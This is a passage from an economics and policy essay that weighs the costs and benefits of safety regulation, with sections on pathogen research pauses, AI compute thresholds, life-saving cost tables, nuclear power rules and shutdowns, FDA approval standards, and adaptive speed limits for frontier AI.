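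The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made a similar distinction between new and existing chemicals. Manufacturers had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before producing a new chemical, but about 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without a safety review. Over the next four decades the agency used the act to restrict only a handful of them. In 1989 it tried to ban most uses of asbestos, but a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later. Congress rewrote the law in 2016 to require reviews of older chemicals, and in 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos the United States still imported.

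A bias against new technology can keep a society exposed to a catastrophic risk that it could otherwise escape. Decades of use do provide evidence of safety that a new technology lacks. This evidence is strong for a chemical that millions of people have handled, because common harms would probably have shown up. But for a catastrophe that would happen only once, fifty safe years rule out only a risk above about 6 percent a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

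### Pauses on dangerous pathogen research

Research that makes viruses more dangerous is a good candidate for the kind of narrow ban that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals.

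The pause stopped 21 projects. Over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, allowed ten of them to resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS projects were meant to adapt the virus to mice, which don't normally catch it, so that researchers could test vaccines and treatments on them. The definition had therefore covered research meant to protect people from the virus as well as the research that worried people.

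The pause also missed some dangerous work. While it was in effect, a Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. Critics worried that the same method would work for smallpox. The pause didn't apply because the project used private money and horsepox was not one of the three listed viruses.

Twenty-one projects are a tiny share of NIH's roughly 50,000 grants, so the pause can hardly have slowed general progress. On the break-even test, even a small reduction in risk would justify the pause, unless the lost work on vaccines and treatments cancelled out the gain. But researchers disagree about how much risk it removed. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) puts the chance of starting a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory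 does such work on influenza. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, replied with a calculation implying about one such accident in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million.

NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when a new system of case-by-case review replaced it. In May 2025, a day before a broader version of that system was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new pause. His order covers any infectious agent or toxin. It lists seven kinds of result, including resistance to useful drugs, that can make a project dangerous if the consequences for society could be significant. It also ends federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries that the government considers a concern or thinks have too little oversight.

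The wider definition avoids the problem of a short list of viruses but can cover more ordinary research. Nature reported in 2025 that NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis researchers often study drug-resistant bacteria to find drugs that still work, so a rule about drug resistance can easily affect their work.

The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a permanent policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without one, and because the suspension lasts until the new policy is in place, it became open-ended. The order also required officials to revise the federal rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA within 90 days, and they missed that deadline too. Screening would have applied to the method the horsepox team used, whatever virus a customer wanted to build.

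### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Lawmakers can't list the dangerous capabilities of an AI model that doesn't exist yet, so several laws instead regulate models based on their training compute, the number of calculations used to train them.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers that exceed it and earn more than $500 million a year must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold.

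These thresholds exempt almost everyone. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40 percent of its top speed. One such chip would need about 7 million hours to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. Reaching the state threshold would cost ten times as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had counted just over 30 models above the EU threshold by mid-2025.

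But some capable models fall below both computing thresholds. Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or piece of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that it matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. The thresholds also don't count the computing power a model uses while answering questions, which gives reasoning models much of their ability.

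Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA sequences from across the tree of life, took about 2 × 10^24 operations. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms because they feared misuse, but neither threshold required them to. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

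A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^25 operations to reach today will take 10^24 in a little over two years. As chips get cheaper, more companies will also exceed the threshold with models that are far behind the frontier.

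The best argument for compute thresholds is that they are easy to verify. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use them as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure against records of chips and cloud services. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what regulators care about more directly, but they are expensive, and someone has to decide which models to test.

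The consequences of crossing a threshold matter as much as its accuracy. If a company only has to test its model and report the results, a crude threshold slows progress little and can pass the break-even test even if it removes little risk. A threshold that triggered a limit on training would slow progress much more and would need to be far more accurate. The EU law also allows corrections, since a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is safe and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it.

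### What slowing all of science would cost

The broadest possible target is all of science. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates what would happen if all scientific research stopped for a year. People in the future would be slightly poorer and die slightly younger. But what he calls a time of perils, when small groups can engineer deadly viruses, would also start a year later.

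A simplified version of his calculation considers a child born as this period begins, and that child's own child. An extra year of peril adds a probability d that each of them loses a lifetime's welfare, so the cost is 2d lifetimes. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises lifetime welfare by about 0.125 percent through higher incomes and 0.261 percent through better health. In this example only the grandchild benefits, because discoveries take decades to spread around the world. The year of science is therefore worth having if

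2d < 0.125 percent + 0.261 percent

which means that d must be below about 0.2 percent. Clancy's fuller models put the limit between 0.13 and 0.15 percent a year.

He estimates the real danger from a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks. About half were superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting short-term events, and the rest were experts on particular risks.

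| | Superforecasters | Experts on biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year in the time of perils | 0.0021 percent | 0.0385 percent |
| Added risk of extinction per year | 0.00016 percent | 0.02286 percent |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is worthwhile, in years of current world welfare | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 472 |

Both groups put the added risk of death well below the limit, so science is clearly worth having if extinction is impossible. In that case, Clancy finds that the average dollar spent on science does at least 48 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If extinction is possible, the answer depends on which group is right. If the experts are right, anyone who expects humanity to have more than a few good centuries ahead would want the pause.

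Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right. Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. Experts also have a mixed record. Their forecasts in a 2014 study implied between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, and apparently only one happened. However, the 2022 tournament had only 14 experts on biological risk and took place before AI systems could help much with laboratory work.

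He gives about a 6 percent chance that the experts are right, that new science would bring the danger forward, and that faster science can't also help to end it. He doesn't draw an overall verdict from this, partly because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. As a rough guide, if science has no effect on extinction in the other 94 percent of cases, this raises the experts' break-even values about sixteenfold, to between 1,500 and 7,500 years of current world welfare. Someone who hopes that humanity will last for tens of thousands of years could still favour a pause.

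That conclusion depends on what ends the time of perils. In Clancy's main model, something outside ordinary science has a 2 percent chance of ending it each year, so it lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year earlier adds one year, or 2 percent, to that average. Faster science can therefore lower extinction risk only if it also makes each of those years at least 2 percent safer. Clancy estimates that a year of better science would reduce the danger by only about 0.26 percent.

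If science itself ends the danger, speeding it up makes the dangerous period both start and end sooner, so there is no extra year of danger. There is some evidence that researchers respond to threats. About 5 percent of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned COVID-19. Experts in the tournament also expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall from 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 percent in the second half of the century. Clancy concludes that society should generally treat faster science and lower biological risk as separate goals.

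### Developing protection first

Policy can also change the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) recommends speeding up technologies that reduce risk and, where necessary, delaying those that increase it. Risk-reducing technologies include those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and less dangerous substitutes for it. Support for solar and wind power is an example of speeding up substitutes.

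Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and protection against it in 20, with a hazard of 0.3 percent a year in between. The cumulative risk over that decade is 3 percent. Either bringing the protection forward or delaying only the dangerous technology by four years lowers the risk to 1.8 percent. A general slowdown that delays both by four years leaves the gap at ten years and the risk at 3 percent. Society also spends four more years with its existing dangers.

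Speeding up protection also makes the break-even test easier to pass, because it need not slow general progress. If s is zero, any reduction in the hazard passes the test. The protection may still not be worth its cost, but it won't raise cumulative risk by delaying progress.

Some protective measures could greatly reduce a particular danger. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about epidemics caused by people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI systems could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, the estimate fell from 1.5 to 0.4 percent, a reduction of almost three quarters. If these epidemics made up a tenth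 of the total hazard, r would be about 7 percent, and the measures seem unlikely to slow general progress by that much. The estimates are expert judgments that nobody has yet tested against real attempts at misuse.

The main objection is that dangerous and protective research are often the same research. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes that useful and harmful techniques were so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He predicted that any attempt to divide a field into useful and harmful subjects would probably fail within a decade.

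The MERS experiments fit his description, since the researchers had to change a dangerous virus to test treatments for it. AI has similar cases. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful and helped start a commercial race.

But the overlap varies widely. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and wastewater monitoring help stop an epidemic and offer almost nothing to someone trying to start one. A government can support these without deciding which virus experiments are too dangerous. Where the overlap is greater, a temporary separation may still be worthwhile. Clancy notes that von Neumann seems to have thought a separation of a few years feasible, and that this could be valuable if transformative AI is close. In the example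 above, a head start of four years removed 40 percent of the risk.

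## Measures that cost more than the risk they remove

A society overpays for safety when it could get the same reduction in risk for less. Suppose two measures would each lower this year's hazard by 0.01 percentage points, one at a cost of 0.2 percent of consumption and the other at a cost of 1 percent. A government that adopts only the more expensive one makes people safer but wastes 0.8 percent of consumption.

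The more expensive measure may be worse than doing nothing. In the earlier example of a society that values its future at 50 times one year's consumption, the measure would cost twice as much as the protection is worth.

### How overpaying can raise total risk

A measure that costs too much usually still lowers the risk it targets. But it can raise total risk by delaying safer technology, which leaves people exposed to the old dangers for longer, or by using up wealth that would have paid for better protection.

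The simulation from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model gives a rough idea of how much risk rules can add by slowing growth. If rules that protect nobody slow the growth of technology from 2 to 1.8 percent a year, society spends a ninth longer at each level of technology. Cumulative risk rises from 0.43 to about 0.48, and the chance of survival falls from 65 to 62 percent.

If the rules instead take a tenth of everyone's consumption forever without slowing growth, people are poorer and so less willing to pay for real safety. With the value of the future held fixed, the planner accepts a hazard about 4 percent higher, and the chance of survival falls by about one percentage point. That is a small effect for such an enormous waste, so delay is the more serious problem in this model.

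### What it costs to save a year of life

Most of the evidence on excess cost comes from tables that compare the cost per life saved of different measures. Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues compiled the best-known table for *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on factory emissions, and converted each to a net cost per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

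Tengs gives some examples in a report for the NCPA, a free-market think tank in the United States.

| Measure | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Advising pregnant women to stop smoking | Less than zero |
| Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease | $236 |
| Breast cancer screening every three years from age 50 to 65 | $2,700 |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 |
| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million |
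| Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million |

In a second study, published in 1996, Tengs and Graham asked how many lives the United States was losing by spending money on the wrong measures. They had national figures for 185 life-saving measures, which together cost $21.4 billion and saved 592,000 years of life each year. They calculated that spending the same money on the measures with the lowest cost per year of life first would have saved 1.23 million years of life and about 60,200 more lives annually, a difference Graham called "statistical murder".

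They repeated the exercise for 139 government regulations and got a similar result. The regulations in force cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 years of life, while the best selection of regulations would have saved 211,000 for the same money.

### The money that nobody was spending

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, traced the environmental measures to their original sources. She reports in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental, and that the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of them into effect. No agency had proposed the most expensive item in the larger study, controlling chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved.

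Tengs replied that the second study had assumed no implementation for 20 of its measures. That leaves at least 59 that the study treated as at least partly in force although no agency required them, including bans on asbestos products that a court had overturned. Money that was never spent can't be reallocated, so part of the saving was imaginary.

Heinzerling also found that the list counted some measures several times. The controls at phosphorus plants appear five times, and two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass factories, $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved, refer to the same measure. The studies leave out non-fatal illness and damage to nature, and they discount future years of life by 5 percent a year. Discounting makes measures that prevent cancer look much less cost-effective, because cancer usually appears decades after exposure.

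Her most damaging point is that more than half of the gain of 60,200 lives was in medicine and only about 5 percent in the control of toxic substances. Moving money within the Environmental Protection Agency accounted for less than 2 percent, or at most 1,200 lives. The study is therefore better evidence about cheap precautions that nobody was taking than about expensive rules, although politicians and economists often cited it as proof that regulation was killing people.

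Cost forecasts can also be wrong. Heinzerling argues that they tend to be too high because companies find cheaper ways to comply once a rule is in force. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared forecasts for 28 rules with later assessments. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

Lower total costs than forecast don't necessarily make rules better value. For ordinary federal rules, the forecast cost of each unit of protection was too low about as often as it was too high. Total costs were lower largely because the rules achieved less than expected, sometimes because companies didn't comply. A rule that costs half as much as forecast and saves half as many lives as forecast has the same cost per life saved. However, protection was cheaper than forecast under rules that used economic incentives,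 such as tradable pollution permits.

The duplicate entries give a rough measure of the error in the comparison. Two estimates of the cost-effectiveness of the same arsenic controls differ by a factor of 22, and two for a ban on one kind of foam insulation differ by a factor of 20. A tenfold gap between two measures therefore means little. But sickle cell screening and the phosphorus controls differ by a factor of more than 20,000, which no likely error could explain. Graham and Vaupel (1981) also found wide gaps in an earlier comparison based on 35 studies. The large differences in cost-effectiveness are therefore real, but the figure of 60,200 is not a reliable estimate of the lives lost because of them.

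### Can the cost of a rule kill people?

When a rule makes people poorer, they spend less on things that keep them alive. If the rule is expensive enough, the resulting deaths could outnumber the lives it saves. Economists have tried to find the level of spending at which this happens.

Early estimates compared the death rates of rich and poor people. They implied that between $8 million and $26 million of cost, in 2015 dollars, leads to one death in the United States. But illness also makes people poor, so the comparison overstates how much income protects people.

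Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, use a method that avoids this problem. Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, had derived the formula:

cost that leads to one death = V/m

V is the value of a statistical life, here $9.4 million, and m is the share of an extra dollar of income that people spend on health. Americans spend 10.9 to 17.8 percent of their income on health care, depending on how one counts insurance and public spending, and health spending rises by about 0.7 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the share of income by 0.7 gives an m of 0.076 to 0.125, and dividing V by m gives one death for every $75 million to $123 million of cost. An updated version, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, gives $83 million to $134 million in 2019 dollars.

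When a rule costs households $100 million, they spend about $10 million less on health. If roughly $10 million of health spending saves one life, the rule causes about one death. The table applies this calculation to measures that each cost $1 billion.

| Cost per life saved directly | Lives saved directly | Lives lost through lower income | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
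| $10 million | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| $50 million | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| $100 million | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| $500 million | 2 | 10 | −8 |

A measure that costs $50 million per life saved fails a normal cost-benefit test by a wide margin, but it still reduces total deaths. Only extremely expensive measures increase them. Broughel and Viscusi compare their range for that threshold with average estimates for nine recent air pollution rules, which cost between $200,000 and $24 million per life saved. All nine averages fall well below the range, but the 90 percent confidence interval for each rule includes zero lives saved.

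Regulation looks much worse under the older, lower estimates of how much lost income leads to one death. Using them, one study estimated that a possible ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico would prevent about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning but cause 8 to 12 through lost income. At $100 million per death, the same loss of income would cause only one or two.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that health spending saves lives at the rate people's willingness to pay implies. If people buy a lot of care that does little for them, losing some of it won't kill many, and the true threshold is higher. Broughel and Viscusi cite a study of Swedish lottery winners that found no effect of wealth on adult deaths. Another study found that Americans who received higher pensions because of a quirk in the law had a slightly higher death rate than those who didn't.

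They answer that such studies usually cover a few years and mostly adults, while income may matter most in childhood and take decades to show its effect. Some evidence supports them. Death rates fell by about 2 percent in American counties four or more years after a tribal casino opened and brought in money.

Correcting other omissions would lower the threshold. The formula counts only health care, but people also protect themselves with better food, housing and cars. Poor people spend a larger share of any extra income on health, so a rule that raises the price of necessities probably does more harm than one that costs the rich the same amount. The figure of $100 million per death is therefore a reasonable guide only to the order of magnitude.

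### Nuclear power and the price of delay

Nuclear power is probably the most important example of a technology that safety rules may have priced out of the market. According to estimates compiled by Our World in Data, accidents and air pollution cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima.

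A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. A coal plant that produces the same amount kills about 200 people a year, while the reactor would be expected to kill about 14 in 60 years. So if a new precaution delays the replacement of the coal plant by a month, the delay causes more deaths than the precaution could prevent even by making the reactor perfectly safe. If the reactor replaces a gas plant, the delay has to last about seven months for this to be true. This doesn't show that existing precautions are worthless, because the low death rate of nuclear power partly reflects them.

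American reactors became far more expensive while their safety rules were multiplying. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. In most industries, costs fall with experience. Even plants of the same standard design got more expensive, and for three of the four designs the first plant was the cheapest.

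To find out why costs rose, researchers broke down the cost of one common plant design into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, on-site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. IFP, a Washington think tank that promotes technological progress, cites the same figure and blames growing regulation for making plants so laborious to build. That is plausible, since a 1988 government cost database listed the spread of safety rules and codes among the causes. It also listed mistakes that crews had to correct, inflexible quality checks and low morale.

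Eash-Gates and colleagues could separate these causes only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspections that interfered with work on site. Another 30 percent came from research and development, mainly a new design that cools itself without pumps in an emergency but needs a much thicker steel shell. The remaining 40 percent or so came from construction crews performing less well, for reasons such as missing tools and materials.

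These categories overlap, because the new design was partly a response to safety concerns and strict rules may have lowered morale. The full share due to safety could therefore be well above 30 percent. But a large share of an increase can be a modest share of the final cost. If the cost of a building doubles and safety inspections cause 30 percent of the rise, removing them would make the building only 15 percent cheaper. The containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for the rest.

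The timing of safety rules may matter as much as their strictness. Many of the extra costs of building U.S. nuclear plants came with delays for last-minute design changes, according to MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* Changing safety rules were one reason for these redesigns, and local conditions were another. A strict rule known before construction starts may therefore cost less than a milder one introduced after the concrete is in place.

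### The new American rules

The United States is now trying to make nuclear regulation cheaper. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, to rewrite its rules within 18 months. The order also requires the commission to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months and to reconsider two principles of radiation protection.

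Radiation regulation relies on two principles. The first is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose of radiation, however small the dose. The second is that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. In January 2026 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright dropped the second principle from his department's own rules, which cover national laboratories and a group of experimental reactors that don't need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

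The NRC decides which safety measures are reasonable by valuing each rem of radiation that one person avoids at about $5,200. This figure is a $9 million value of life multiplied by a risk of 5.8 deaths for every 10,000 people who receive one rem each. If the risk estimate is right and operators stop spending at that price, the principle leads them to pay close to the optimal price for safety. If small doses are only a tenth as dangerous, the true price is about $90 million per life saved, and the spending could cause roughly as many deaths as it prevents.

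The dispute is partly about whether low doses of radiation cause harm. In July 2025 a report by the Idaho National Laboratory recommended dropping the principle that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", because studies had not shown detectable harm from doses of up to 5 rem a year, the current limit for workers. Critics point to a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, which found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, and that the rise was if anything steeper at low doses. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had rejected petitions to abandon the linear model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses.

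The White House argues that overcautious regulation has nearly stopped reactor construction, and that only two reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, replies that the administration's changes destroy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence and make a serious accident much more likely. Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners in June 2025, which strengthened concern about the commission's independence.

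Some of the savings probably don't require weaker protection. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. Little of the evidence on construction costs concerns radiation limits themselves. If frequent rule changes were a major cause of overruns, a quick rewrite that a later government reverses could make reactors more expensive.

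### Closing reactors in Japan and Germany

Shutdowns are a cleaner test of excess cost than construction, because the plants already exist and the alternative is visible immediately.

Japan stopped all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and burned imported fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less electricity in response, and that more died in very cold weather. It estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which have 28 percent of the country's population.

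By comparison, Neidell and colleagues put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and cited a projection of 130 from radiation. They concluded that higher electricity prices had probably caused more deaths nationwide within four years than the accident had. The abstract of the later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops this comparison, which relied on extrapolating from a few cities to the rest of the country.

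The evacuation deaths are hard to classify because the accident led to them, but the immediate cause was a safety measure. Many of the dead were elderly people evacuated from hospitals and nursing homes, and some would probably have survived if the authorities had moved fewer people or moved them more slowly. If one also attributes those deaths to precaution, radiation accounts for a very small part of the total.

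The German government closed about half of the country's nuclear capacity in the years after Fukushima and the last three reactors in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data on power plants and machine learning to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. It puts the phase-out's cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

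The 2019 draft by Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. That version implied about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published range is lower, which shows how much such estimates depend on the details of the method.

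If an accident like Fukushima costs €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government estimated in 2016, the closures would have to prevent a 1.5 percent chance of one each year to be worth €3 billion a year, and a 4 percent chance to be worth €8 billion. Worldwide, there have been two accidents on this scale in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 10,000. At that rate, nine reactors have about a 0.09 percent chance of one each year. An accident would have to be at least 16 times as likely as that, or 16 times as costly as assumed, for the phase-out to break even.

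German voters may have had other reasons to support the nuclear phase-out, such as concern about waste or a dislike of living near reactors, and these can be legitimate. But the phase-out clearly failed as a way to save lives. Germany could have closed coal plants first and reactors later.

### One standard for every disease

Economists have calculated how strict the standard for drug approval should be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make two mistakes. It can approve a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects without any benefit, or it can reject one that does work. By convention, trials for nearly every disease must limit the chance of the first mistake to the same 2.5 percent.

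A simple version of the calculation shows why that can't be optimal. Suppose half of all drugs that reach this stage work, and the trial is large enough to detect a working drug 90 percent of the time at the usual standard. Let z be the trial's test statistic, which averages 0 for a useless drug and d for a working one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Let k be the harm from approving a useless drug divided by the harm from rejecting a working one. The agency minimises expected harm if it approves the drug when

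z > d/2 + ln(k)/d

With d at about 3.24, the best standards are as follows.

| Harm from rejecting a working drug, relative to approving a useless one | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Resulting chance of rejecting a working drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 18 percent | 1 percent |
| Equal | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| One third | 2.5 percent | 10 percent |
| One tenth | 1 percent | 18 percent |

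The usual standard for approving drugs is right only if approving a useless drug is about three times as bad as rejecting one that works. For a fatal disease with no treatment, rejecting a drug that works is probably worse.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how strict the standard for drug approval should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They used data on each disease's severity and frequency, and included harm to patients during the trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best standard allowed a 24 to 28 percent chance of approving a useless drug, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which often progresses slowly, the best figure was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the FDA's standard was too lax.

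A uniform standard can impose excess costs on some patients and too much risk on others. Making it stricter or more lenient for everyone would help one group and harm the other. A critic who looked only at its average strictness might miss both problems.

The exact figures are less certain than the direction of the result. If only one drug in five works, instead of one in two, the best standard in the first row of the table falls from 18 to 9 percent. A looser standard might itself reduce the share of tested drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to test drugs they don't expect to work. The calculation also leaves out what patients and insurers spend on useless drugs.

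The FDA is already more flexible than the 2.5 percent convention suggests. Since 1992 it has allowed accelerated approval for serious diseases, often based on early signs such as a shrinking tumour, and required companies to confirm the benefit later. A 2024 review found that fewer than half of the cancer drugs given accelerated approval more than five years earlier had shown a clinical benefit in later trials. Under Isakov and colleagues' method, some such failures would be acceptable for the deadliest cancers, provided that companies finish the trials and the FDA withdraws the drugs that fail.

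### Counting ordinary deaths

All these estimates cover deaths that happen often enough to measure. Tengs and Graham needed to know how many lives each measure saves in a typical year, so their list couldn't include protection against a disaster that has never happened. Their 5 percent discount rate would also have made protection against disasters in the distant future look almost worthless.

A small change in the risk of catastrophe could reverse many of these comparisons. The higher estimate for the German phase-out is 1,100 deaths a year. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would cause as many deaths on average if it had a one in 4.5 million chance of happening each year. Closing German reactors probably did nothing to prevent such a war, but a decision about whether a country should learn to enrich uranium for its power plants could easily change the risk by that much in either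 direction, and nobody can measure a difference so small.

The lives saved by reducing catastrophic risk can also outweigh the deaths caused by lost income. If every $100 million spent causes one such death, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package against catastrophic risk would kill about 4,000 Americans, but they estimate that it would save at least 181,500 on average. The package would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by only 0.0022 percentage points, about a forty-fifth of the reduction they assume.

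## Limits on the speed of frontier AI, set before the danger is measured

Regulators of drugs and power plants can count at least some of the deaths that result from allowing or restricting them. A regulator of frontier AI has much less evidence, because nobody has measured how likely the most capable systems are to cause a catastrophe, or how much safety research lowers that chance. A limit on the speed of development may therefore turn out to be needlessly strict or far too lax. Delaying the decision doesn't avoid the problem, since companies keep building while the government waits.

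Either mistake can last, for instance if a treaty locks in the rule or if companies have already released the systems it should have covered. While the danger is unknown, the best rule depends partly on how people find out about it.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

People discover some of a technology's dangers as time passes, because scientists study it or slow side effects appear, and others only by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes only learning over time, which is one reason it supports gradual adoption. In a 2025 paper on how learning about harms affects AI adoption, the economist Joshua Gans assumed that people learn through use. His model generally supports faster adoption, because use reveals the harms sooner, and the case is stronger if people can stop using the technology afterwards.

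Suppose a technology that nobody can withdraw brings 100 in benefits if it is safe and does 1,000 in harm if it is dangerous, with a 5 percent chance of danger. Each year of delay forgoes 4 of the 100 in benefits. If the technology is dangerous, a year of learning has a 50 percent chance of revealing the danger, in which case society goes no further. A trial at one-tenth scale brings a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the harm.

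| Choice | Expected value if time reveals the danger | Expected value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Full use now | 45 | 45 |
| No use for a year, then full use unless the danger has appeared | 66 | 41 |
| A trial for a year, then full use unless the danger has appeared | 64 | 64 |

Waiting a year is the best choice in one column and the worst in the other. The trial does well in both, so a government that doesn't know how it will learn about the danger has a reason to allow slow growth rather than impose a ban or set no limits.

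### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a technology's level, meaning how capable it is or how widely people use it, can rise but never fall. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. A company decides how quickly to raise the level. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure.

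The regulator can use taxes, penalties or outright limits. It doesn't know what else the company might learn, or exactly how much the company's interests differ from society's, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result, which is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would go if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and forbids the company to go faster. The limit changes as evidence arrives, and the company may go slower.

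The proof has two cases. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the speed the regulator would choose itself. If the company knows more, it may sometimes slow down. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any news bad enough to slow it down would worry society even more, so slowing down can only help. The regulator therefore never does worse than if it ran the technology itself, and no other rule can guarantee a better result.

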